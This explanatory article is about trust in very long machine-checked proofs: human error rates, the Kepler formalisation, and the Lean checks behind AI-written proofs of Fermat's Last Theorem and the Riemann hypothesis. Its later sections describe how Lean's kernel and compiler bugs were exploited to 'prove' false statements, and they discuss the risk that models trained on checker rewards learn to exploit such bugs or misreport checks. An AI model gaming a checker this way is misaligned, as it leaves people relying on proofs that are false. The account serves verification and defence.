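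Readers also raise more false alarms as a derivation gets longer. A reader who wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 correct steps. With two such readers, the chance is 86 per cent. Over 17 million correct steps, a single reader would raise about 17,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to recheck every one.

### Errors that survive review

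Reviews of published mathematics papers give some evidence of how many errors remain after refereeing. Bernstein reports that in 2022 Leslie Lamport went through all 84 of the mathematician George Bergman's public reviews of papers. In 28 of them, Bergman had reported what Lamport considered a serious error, and in 11 of those the claimed result was false. If a third of papers contain a serious error, the model implies an average of about 0.4 such errors per paper, or one in every 2,500 steps if a paper has 1,000 steps.

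Bernstein considers this weak evidence about mathematics in general. Bergman was a specialist in one area of algebra, the papers he reviewed may not have been typical, and Lamport didn't publish his list of errors for others to check. But the number of published corrections is also a poor guide to how many papers contain errors. Journals had corrected well under 1 per cent of papers in almost every area of mathematics. Lamport says this is because few reviewers read as carefully as Bergman.

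*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues, from evidence it admits is anecdotal, that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than proofs of false claims. Bergman's reviews fit this pattern by a modest margin, with 17 of the 28 reporting a serious error but no false result.

### Hume's argument

The worry about long proofs is much older than proof assistants. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but pointed out that the people who apply them are not. He thought anyone who finishes a proof should consider how often such reasoning has gone wrong. He concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", and that the probability is lower for more intricate questions.

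Hume used the example of a merchant's accounts to argue that even the simplest addition is only very probable. Nobody is certain of the total of a very long column of figures, but the total would be certain if each addition of two numbers along the way were certain. Merchants organised their accounts so that they didn't have to depend on the accountant's skill alone. Hume also observed that a mathematician becomes more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends and then other scholars approve it.

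Hume then argued that an estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs correcting, and so does the correction. He argued that each correction lowers confidence a little, and an endless series of them should reduce it to nothing. He didn't think anyone could believe this. In his view, people keep their beliefs because the mind can't follow such strained reasoning for more than a step or two.

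Millican (2025), in *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason*, defends the first part of the argument and rejects the second. Suppose you solve a quadratic equation and will lose £1,000 if your answer is wrong. If you get such equations right 95 per cent of the time, it makes sense to pay up to £50 for insurance. But your estimate could be too low as well as too high, so doubting it gives you no reason to lower it. Millican also argues that your confidence should depend on your record at solving equations, regardless of your record at judging your own reliability. If he is right, long proofs become less certain, but the doubt has a definite size, and people can reduce it by checking.

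### Why checking helps

Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, argues that the chances of being right at each step of reasoning don't simply multiply. If they did, checking a proof ought to make its conclusion less secure, because checking adds steps. In her example, a mechanic says that a car needs a new battery. The owner thinks the mechanic is right 90 per cent of the time, and is 80 per cent sure of that estimate. Multiplying gives 72 per cent. But if the owner has misjudged the mechanic, the mechanic might still be right about the battery. If the chance of that is one half, it adds 10 percentage points, making 82 per cent.

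A conclusion can likewise be true even if a step in its proof is wrong. So the formula at the start of this section gives the chance that the derivation is correct, and the chance that the conclusion is true may be higher. How much higher depends on the other reasons to believe it. If the only evidence that a bridge controller is safe is a 10,000-step derivation, and one step is wrong, engineers may be no better off than before they had the derivation.

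Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that formal derivations would be so long that, in the present state of knowledge, linking an ordinary proof to one can't increase anyone's confidence in the theorem. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, disagrees, and describes practices that help mathematicians judge reliably whether a proof meets the formal standard. Pelc's objection is strongest when nobody has written the derivation out, and has much less force once a program has checked a complete one.

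### How confidence can jump

The formula treats every step as equally necessary, but proofs often support a claim in several ways. A chain of 20 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, has an 18 per cent chance of failing. If two independent chains of 10 such steps would each establish the claim, the chance that both fail is only 0.9 per cent.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, used a computer model to study how this affects belief. They represented proofs as networks that link each claim to those it relies on and those that rely on it. Their data came from 48 proofs in the proof assistant Coq and five human works, including Euclid's *Elements* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

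In the simulation, an imaginary reader starts out slightly inclined to believe each claim. The reader then revisits each claim ten times on average, and tends to believe it if they believe the claims linked to it. Belief can spread forwards, from premises to conclusions, or backwards, when a plausible conclusion makes the earlier steps look more plausible. Viteri and DeDeo call the backward kind abductive reasoning.

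A reader who is very likely to misjudge each link remains unsure about the theorem. But once the error rate falls below roughly 10 per cent, confidence rises sharply throughout the network. At an error rate of 1 per cent, confidence is above 99 per cent for most of the theorems and 98.9 per cent for the four colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims. If that proof were a single chain of the same length, the reader would have essentially no chance of getting through it without an error.

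Confidence in a theorem depends on the number of links between claims as well as the number of claims. The network for Wiles's proof has only 142 claims, but confidence in its theorem reaches just 94 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo think this is partly because human authors don't mention a familiar lemma every time they use it, so the network has fewer routes between claims. They also found that proofs consist of tightly connected modules, which let a reader become confident in one part while still doubting another.

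More confidence in one direction of reasoning doesn't always help. A reader who trusts the backward direction far more than the forward one may begin to doubt the conclusion, and then reject sound steps because they lead to it. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox. Too much trust in the forward direction can cause a similar problem, because doubt about one early step may spread to everything that follows from it.

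The simulation describes how people might come to believe a proof, but it doesn't show that their belief would be correct. Viteri and DeDeo warn that a proof with an error could also lead mathematicians to believe "incorrectly but explosively" in its conclusion. They didn't have a collection of invalid proofs to test this on.

A jump in confidence is justified if the separate routes to a claim are independent, or if there is other evidence for the conclusion, such as numerical tests. Two arguments that a bridge is safe give little more support than one if they rely on the same faulty survey. In the proof networks, some claims are used hundreds of times more often than average, so an error in one could affect many routes at once. The reader must also have examined the connections, and nobody could examine more than a tiny part of them in a derivation with millions of lines.

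### Rare errors and wandering attention

So far *d* has been constant, but people tend to get worse at spotting things during a long, monotonous task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

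If proof checkers behaved in the same way, the effect would be large. In a 1,000-step derivation with a 1 per cent error rate, a reader with a 7 per cent chance of missing each error would catch them all about half the time, but with a 30 per cent chance this would fall to 5 per cent of the time. Making errors rarer would still reduce the number left after reading. If the share of wrong steps fell from 50 to 1 per cent and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, the share still wrong after reading would fall from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent.

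Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. It also describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, which was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Having two people search together was one of the changes that didn't help, which is another reason to doubt that a second reader always brings the gain in the table.

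People may miss errors partly because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

None of these experiments involved proofs. Searching an image takes seconds, while a mathematician may spend several minutes working out why one line follows from another. That effort might keep them attentive. But machine derivations can contain long stretches of trivial steps, and checking those may be more like screening baggage.

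### How long reading would take

Reviewing computer code is closer to reading a formal derivation. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at once, and recommends a limit of 200 to 400 lines. A summary of the same study on mikeconley.ca suggests that reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour, then more slowly.

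The study counted only the defects reviewers found, so it doesn't show exactly how many they missed. Programmers may also make mistakes at different rates in small and large pieces of code. But if a reviewer finds defects at a steady rate, more will go unnoticed in an hour spent on 1,000 lines than in an hour spent on 200.

Code reviewers are often advised to read no more than about 200 lines an hour when reviewing carefully. At that speed, reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take 85,000 hours, or more than 42 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Greiffenhagen's referees could check about 9,000 ordinary papers in the same time. The seven independent readers in the earlier calculation would need almost 300 working years in total.

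A large team could finish sooner. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 175,187 modules. The average module is about 97 lines long. One person could read a module of that length in half an hour, and 1,000 people could read them all in 85 hours each. But only one person would have read each line, and nobody would have seen how the whole proof fits together. One of the programs Sutherland used to check the proof took less than 28 minutes.

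The estimate of 200 lines an hour could also be too high, since some lines of Lean are as dense as the last one in the cell culture proof. But even at ten times that speed, reading a derivation this long would take 8,500 hours.

### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians ran into this problem with a proof much shorter than 17 million lines. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and relied on some 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

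The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed a panel of 12 referees. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal accepted the proof anyway, and it appeared in full in 2006.

The referees' 99 per cent was a judgement rather than a figure calculated from error rates. They had studied the argument's structure and may have had good reasons to think it would work. But they couldn't rule out an error in the parts they hadn't checked, and more time from the same people might not have helped much.

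In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. The work also led him and others to re-examine the original proof. In *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) reorganised the argument to make it clearer, added a 13-page addendum on one part of it, and listed errors in the published version.

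The team finished the formal proof in August 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that the proof uses the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The main part shows that the conjecture follows from three claims that take a lot of computation to prove. An ordinary processor can check the main part in about five hours, or about 40 minutes if the proof is in a more convenient format.

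The formal proof confirmed that the referees had been right about the conjecture. It took a team more than 11 years to produce, so at that time formalisation didn't save people any work overall. But anyone could now repeat the whole check with the same care, whereas another panel of referees would have had to start again and might also have run out of energy.

### Spot checks

The referees might have tried checking a random sample of the calculations. Sampling works well when errors are common. If 1 per cent of the steps in a long derivation are wrong, a reader who never misses an error and checks 300 random steps has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

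If one step in a million-step derivation is wrong, checking 1,000 random steps gives a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the reader would have to check 950,000. Sampling can show that errors are rare, but a single error is enough to invalidate a derivation, and a deceptive system would need to insert only one.

In the early 1990s computer scientists found a way around this problem, called probabilistically checkable proofs. A program rewrites a formal proof in a longer form designed so that a random check is likely to expose any attempt to prove something that has no proof. Without the rewriting, a random check could easily miss an error. If two lists of a million numbers differ in one place, comparing a few random entries will almost certainly miss the difference.

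A computer can treat each list as points on a curve and find the simplest polynomial that passes through all of them. Two different polynomials of this kind agree in fewer than a million places. If the computer works out their values at a billion places, using a number system with a little over a billion elements, the values will differ in at least 99.9 per cent of those places, so comparing them at one random place will almost certainly reveal that the lists were different. The merchants in Hume's example also relied on the structure of their accounts to expose mistakes, but with this method a single difference between the lists changes nearly every value in the record.

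Probabilistically checkable proofs combine this idea with tests that the encoded values are consistent with one another and with the rules of logic. The checking program reads the statement and a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the encoded proof, however long the original was. An encoding of a correct proof always passes, but if the statement has no proof of the permitted length, anything offered as one will fail at least half the time. Its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

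The guarantee covers only whether a proof exists, so a valid encoding of a correct proof will pass even if someone's own derivation of the theorem has a mistake. Reading the encoding also doesn't help anyone understand the argument, because a single bit may depend on thousands of steps and there are no lines of reasoning to follow. People need a program to choose the bits and do the calculations, so they have to trust that program instead of their own reading.

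## If a program checks every step, what is left to trust?

A program checks every step the same way, however long the proof, but people who rely on it have to trust its code and whatever it runs on. In a proof assistant such as Lean, most of that trust rests on the kernel. In 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept false statements. Lean was also used that year to check the two longest Lean proofs so far, both written largely by AI.

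### How a kernel checks a derivation

Lean treats every statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. The kernel checks the bridge theorem's proof, `fun x hb => h2 x (h1 x hb)`, from the inside out.

| Expression | What it proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
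| `hb` | *x* has property B | Assumption |
| `h1 x hb` | *x* has property I | h1 turns a proof of B for *x* into a proof of I |
| `h2 x (h1 x hb)` | *x* doesn't have property F | h2 turns a proof of I for *x* into a proof of not-F |
| `fun x hb => h2 x (h1 x hb)` | Anything with property B lacks property F | The steps above work for any *x* |

The last row matches the theorem's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. It would reject `h2 x hb`, because h2 needs a proof that *x* has property I, and hb only proves B.

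Sometimes two types match only after a calculation. A proof that a bridge has four inspectors also proves that it has 2 + 2 inspectors, but the kernel has to calculate that 2 + 2 is 4. Much of a kernel's code handles comparisons like this and new definitions.

Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use its statement without repeating its proof. The kernel can therefore check a huge proof as a long series of separate pieces. For the Riemann hypothesis, one program Sutherland ran went through 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations.

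A kernel with a few thousand lines of code can check millions of lines of proof because, unlike a tired human reader, it applies the same rules to the last line as to the first. If its code handles every kind of step correctly, it will check a proof of any length correctly. If it has a bug, it will miss one kind of error every time and catch the rest. Someone who isn't trying to cheat is unlikely to write the odd construction that triggers the bug.

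But someone trying to cheat may need only one bug to prove anything. Suppose the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Then "0 = 1 or P" is provable for any statement P, because its first half is. But the kernel can also prove that 0 isn't 1, so P follows.

### Axioms and the compiler

A kernel accepts axioms without proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any integer *n* greater than 2. An author could declare the theorem as an axiom and then prove it from that axiom in one line. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

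Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets people treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third picks a member from any nonempty collection. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The list also shows whether a proof contains `sorry`, the word Lean authors use to mark an unfinished part.

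The security company Trail of Bits exploited a different kind of axiom in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean has a shortcut called `native_decide`. It compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and gives the kernel the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and the compiled code as well as the kernel.

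Trail of Bits found that the compiled code for one function, which cuts a slice out of a piece of text, gave a wrong result. For a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Trail of Bits therefore used ordinary evaluation to prove that the slice was empty, and `native_decide` to prove that the same slice contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, the two proofs imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed blue check marks beside the result.

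Every step the kernel checked followed from the axioms it had received, so this wasn't a kernel bug. One of those axioms was false. Someone who looked only at the check marks would have missed the trick, but the axiom listing exposes it by showing a fourth axiom, with `native_decide` in its name, alongside the three standard ones.

Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of it about three hours after the report and fixed the rest five days later.

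### Notation, the build process and hardware

Lean authors can invent their own notation and commands, which is convenient for mathematicians but also helps a dishonest author hide what a file really does. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a debate between two programmers named Max and Thomas, points out that even `theorem` is a command that authors can redefine. A file could therefore display a famous theorem while Lean processes a different one.

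Lean files can also contain programs that run during the build, when Lean turns source files into proofs for the kernel. Such a program could write to the disk and tamper with Lean itself. People who check untrusted proofs therefore build them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

They can then export the proof to a plain data file, which holds the definitions, statements and proofs in the form the kernel reads. The file contains no code that can run, so another checker on another machine can read it safely.

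Hardware can fail too, by accident or through an attack. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in a pattern that changes data stored nearby. If people repeat a check on different machines and get the same result, that result is very unlikely to come from an accidental fault.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel bug is more serious, because the axiom listing doesn't reveal it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker.

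Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura explained it in an August postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug involved types that people define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested definition like this into a simpler form before using it. The translation dropped any part of the definition that played no role in building members, so the kernel never checked that part. An author could put a malformed expression there and use it to derive a contradiction.

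Lean's front end, which reads ordinary source code, would have caught the malformed expression. Kumar's proof bypassed the front end by using a program to send the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but its older version had a separate bug that made it accept the malformed expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

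Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, and replaying it through the kernel didn't catch the error because the kernel made the same mistake again. Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent program had not been enough. De Moura's postmortem, published a day before Brossard's message, was more optimistic. He wrote that the method still works, because the attack needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. His developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

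A few days before Kumar's disproof, Patrick Hulin had found another bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could exploit Hulin's bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so checking an exported proof was safe. Lean developers later fixed a group of bugs, some of which would also have affected exported proofs unless people used a second checker. Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle, which the Flyspeck team used for part of the Kepler proof.

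### Independent checkers and Comparator

Developers have responded partly by writing more checkers. Lean (2026) lists several besides the official kernel, including nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug or a limitation to investigate.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers by December 2026. The arena tests them on proofs that they should accept and proofs that they should reject. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that this experimental program accepted 100 of 102 good proofs and rejected all 49 bad ones. But the bad proofs can only represent tricks that somebody has already thought of.

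The 36 checkers also aren't all independent, so some can miss the same errors, just as human readers can. Sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda. Lean4lean had the bug that Kumar exploited because its author copied the kernel's method for handling those definitions.

A different problem is that a proof may be correct but prove the wrong statement. Comparator is a tool for catching this. For example, a file might end with a theorem called `RiemannHypothesis`, but its author might have redefined that name to mean "1 = 1". To use Comparator, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file, usually with `sorry` in place of a proof, and lists the permitted axioms. An example configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits the three standard ones.

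Comparator then builds the untrusted solution in a sandbox and examines the export. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms, if the check succeeds, the solution proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. This assumes, among other things, that the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and the user hasn't compiled the solution beforehand, since doing so could have altered the trusted file. Kumar's bug worked even against Comparator, according to the Lean release notes. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement in the trusted file expresses the intended claim.

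### Checkers that come with a proof

A more ambitious defence is to prove that a checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Breitner, who works on Lean, began trying to do this in July 2026 during a break from his normal work. Claude wrote code to his instructions.

His first design had the checker justify every step it took in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. This was too slow, and he abandoned it after several weeks. He later created con-leche, which doesn't have to justify each step as it runs because a proof about the checker itself establishes that it accepts only good proofs. That proof also deals with the possibility that Lean's rules, and not just the code that applies them, contain a contradiction.

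The guarantee holds only if set theory is consistent, which almost all mathematicians believe. Con-leche is written in Lean, and a proof about its code doesn't show that the compiler translates the code correctly, which is what went wrong in Trail of Bits' example. Another program also has to check con-leche's correctness proof, but people need to examine that proof only once for each version, however many theorems they use con-leche to check.

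### Would an AI system exploit a bug by itself?

AI companies can train models to write proofs by rewarding each proof that a checker accepts. If exploiting a bug in the checker is easier than proving a theorem, a model might learn to exploit bugs instead. De Moura expects more attacks, and Brossard quotes his comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Breitner regards the worry as theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though some publicity stunts have made it look that way. Since he helps fix these bugs, he would probably hear of a clear case. But a successful exploit might look like an ordinary proof, and AI companies may not publish everything their models do in training.

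Max thinks that models trained in this way will inevitably cheat. He points out that OpenAI has reported several bugs to Lean's developers, and that it isn't clear whether OpenAI was looking for all of them or found some because a model was cheating. He has bet Thomas $256 that within a year, someone will post a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean programmers. Either a bug or a subtly wrong statement would count.

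Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people would notice them quickly. Most attacks have to use a few unusual commands that a text search can find, and objects that fool the kernel tend to cause errors elsewhere. For example, Lean reports an error when someone writes Kumar's malformed definition as ordinary source code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, because AI models can easily write 100 million lines.

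### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 Anthropic used its AI model Claude to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an 11-day run that produced about 13 million lines of Lean, containing 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages, but it relied on a lot of published work that nobody had yet formalised.

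People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on what to do next. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, proved them and checked one another's work. Before agents tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. The kernel would have rejected any supposed proof of a false statement, so the agents' reviews mainly saved effort.

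According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and Comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. Nanoda accepted the proof too.

Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalise the theorem since 2024. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he notes that Claude formalised an exposition from 1995, while his own project follows a more modern proof.

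Checking the code wasn't easy, even for an expert. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes running it in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and running out of memory almost at once. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Buzzard's check therefore depended on a computer from the company whose work he was checking. The code is public, so people with their own large machines can repeat the check, but most mathematicians don't have one.

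### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules, with no readable paper. Its final file proves the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, including the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished most of the important checks by that evening. The table shows what he had done by 22:05 Universal Time.

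| What could have gone wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't compile | Compile every module | No errors |
| The proof uses an extra axiom | List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Someone has altered Mathlib | Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| The build bypassed the kernel | Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
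| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche | All accepted |
| The theorems don't match the intended statements | Compare them with a separate statement file, using con-leche | All five match |

Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-slicing problem that Trail of Bits found. If that problem had helped Alpöge's proof pass, an extra axiom would have appeared on the list.

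Other difficulties were limitations of the checkers. Lean4lean reached its time limit on five modules, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron, another verified checker, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. The newer version of con-leche supported it and checked the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

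Torres reports that Simon DeDeo, one of the two researchers behind the simulation of belief in proofs, also compiled the code after Sutherland did. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which started from Alpöge's archive and reached the same result on 21 November.

That day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They organised their certification around four questions that Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file. The communities had run the checkers on this file so that any malicious code in the source could not interfere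 with them.

They were slightly premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the export. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the kernel's runs on it were still going on the morning of 22 November. This made little difference to the case for the proof, because the official kernel had already accepted every module in Sutherland's replay. Maier also reports that a second build in a sandbox gave exactly the same export, which is good evidence that the code hadn't tampered with the build.

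Some of Alpöge's code skips the front end's usual checks, as Kumar's false disproof did. Maier considers this acceptable in principle, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so the independent checkers mattered more than they would for ordinary Lean code. To pass all of them, a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each one, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it has no such bugs.

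### The page count and the shorter proof

Alpöge at first said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. News reports, including TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), repeated the number. On 23 November he admitted that the number was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Futurism, 28 November 2026). The checkers never used the written version, so the false number didn't affect their results.

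Much of the Lean code turned out to be unnecessary too. Volunteers tried deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use, but this removed at most 8 per cent, and they couldn't get the result to compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000.

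Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer with Mathlib already installed can build the compact version in one or two hours. Jay also estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on the 250,000-page figure. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310.

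Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition with Comparator. All six kernels it ran accepted the proof, and the five statements matched. The team ran Comparator without its sandbox because the university's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with it on.

The rewrite also makes it conceivable again to read the whole text. At 200 lines an hour, the compact edition would take 380 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work, compared with 85,000 hours for the original. The readable edition would take 1,500 hours, though each line should be easier to follow.

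### Who did the checking

Nobody read the 17 million lines before the communities certified the proof. Programs checked the steps and compared the statements, while people decided which checks to run, supplied the computers and judged whether the results were good enough. People had also written and reviewed Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis years earlier, and they read it again in November.

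AI agents did much of the work in between. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so versions of the same AI model helped to find the proof, write it in Lean and test it. If Claude Code had misreported a result, one researcher might not have noticed.

The verdict is unlikely to be the result of misreporting. Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, Rubinstein published his scripts, and dozens of other people had compiled the code. Anyone can download the export and check it without using an AI agent or compiling Alpöge's code. With Con-leche, this check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a machine that can run 64 threads at once.

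## Can people tell whether a formal statement says what was meant?

Even a two-line statement can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his Xena blog that is equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The Lean definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ doesn't equal *c*ⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because a false statement can be well formed. A faithful version would require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

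This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that formalises "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number. The result is a statement about natural numbers, 3/2 = 1, which Lean can prove because it rounds down when it divides natural numbers. Other theorems have assumptions that nothing could satisfy, so they are true only in the way that any claim about every bridge in a county is true if the county has no bridges.

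### How much there is to read

Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake in his two lines. Other statements take much longer to check, because the reader also has to check the definitions behind them. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof that the list is complete. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous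 problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is right. A proof does rule out some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so nobody could prove that the list was complete. But a proof wouldn't reveal an extra group or a family that was too broad, because the list would still include every finite simple group. The Hodge statement came without a proof, so it lacks even this partial evidence.

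Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that the main theorem is missing from the code in about 38 of 290 cases. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who knew only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

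### Errors that experts missed

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand. They wrote only the statements, which they released as AnnalsChallenge, a test for AI systems that write proofs. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields with Lean experience, reviewed every statement in depth for missing assumptions and badly handled special cases. They then ran three AI audits on each file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

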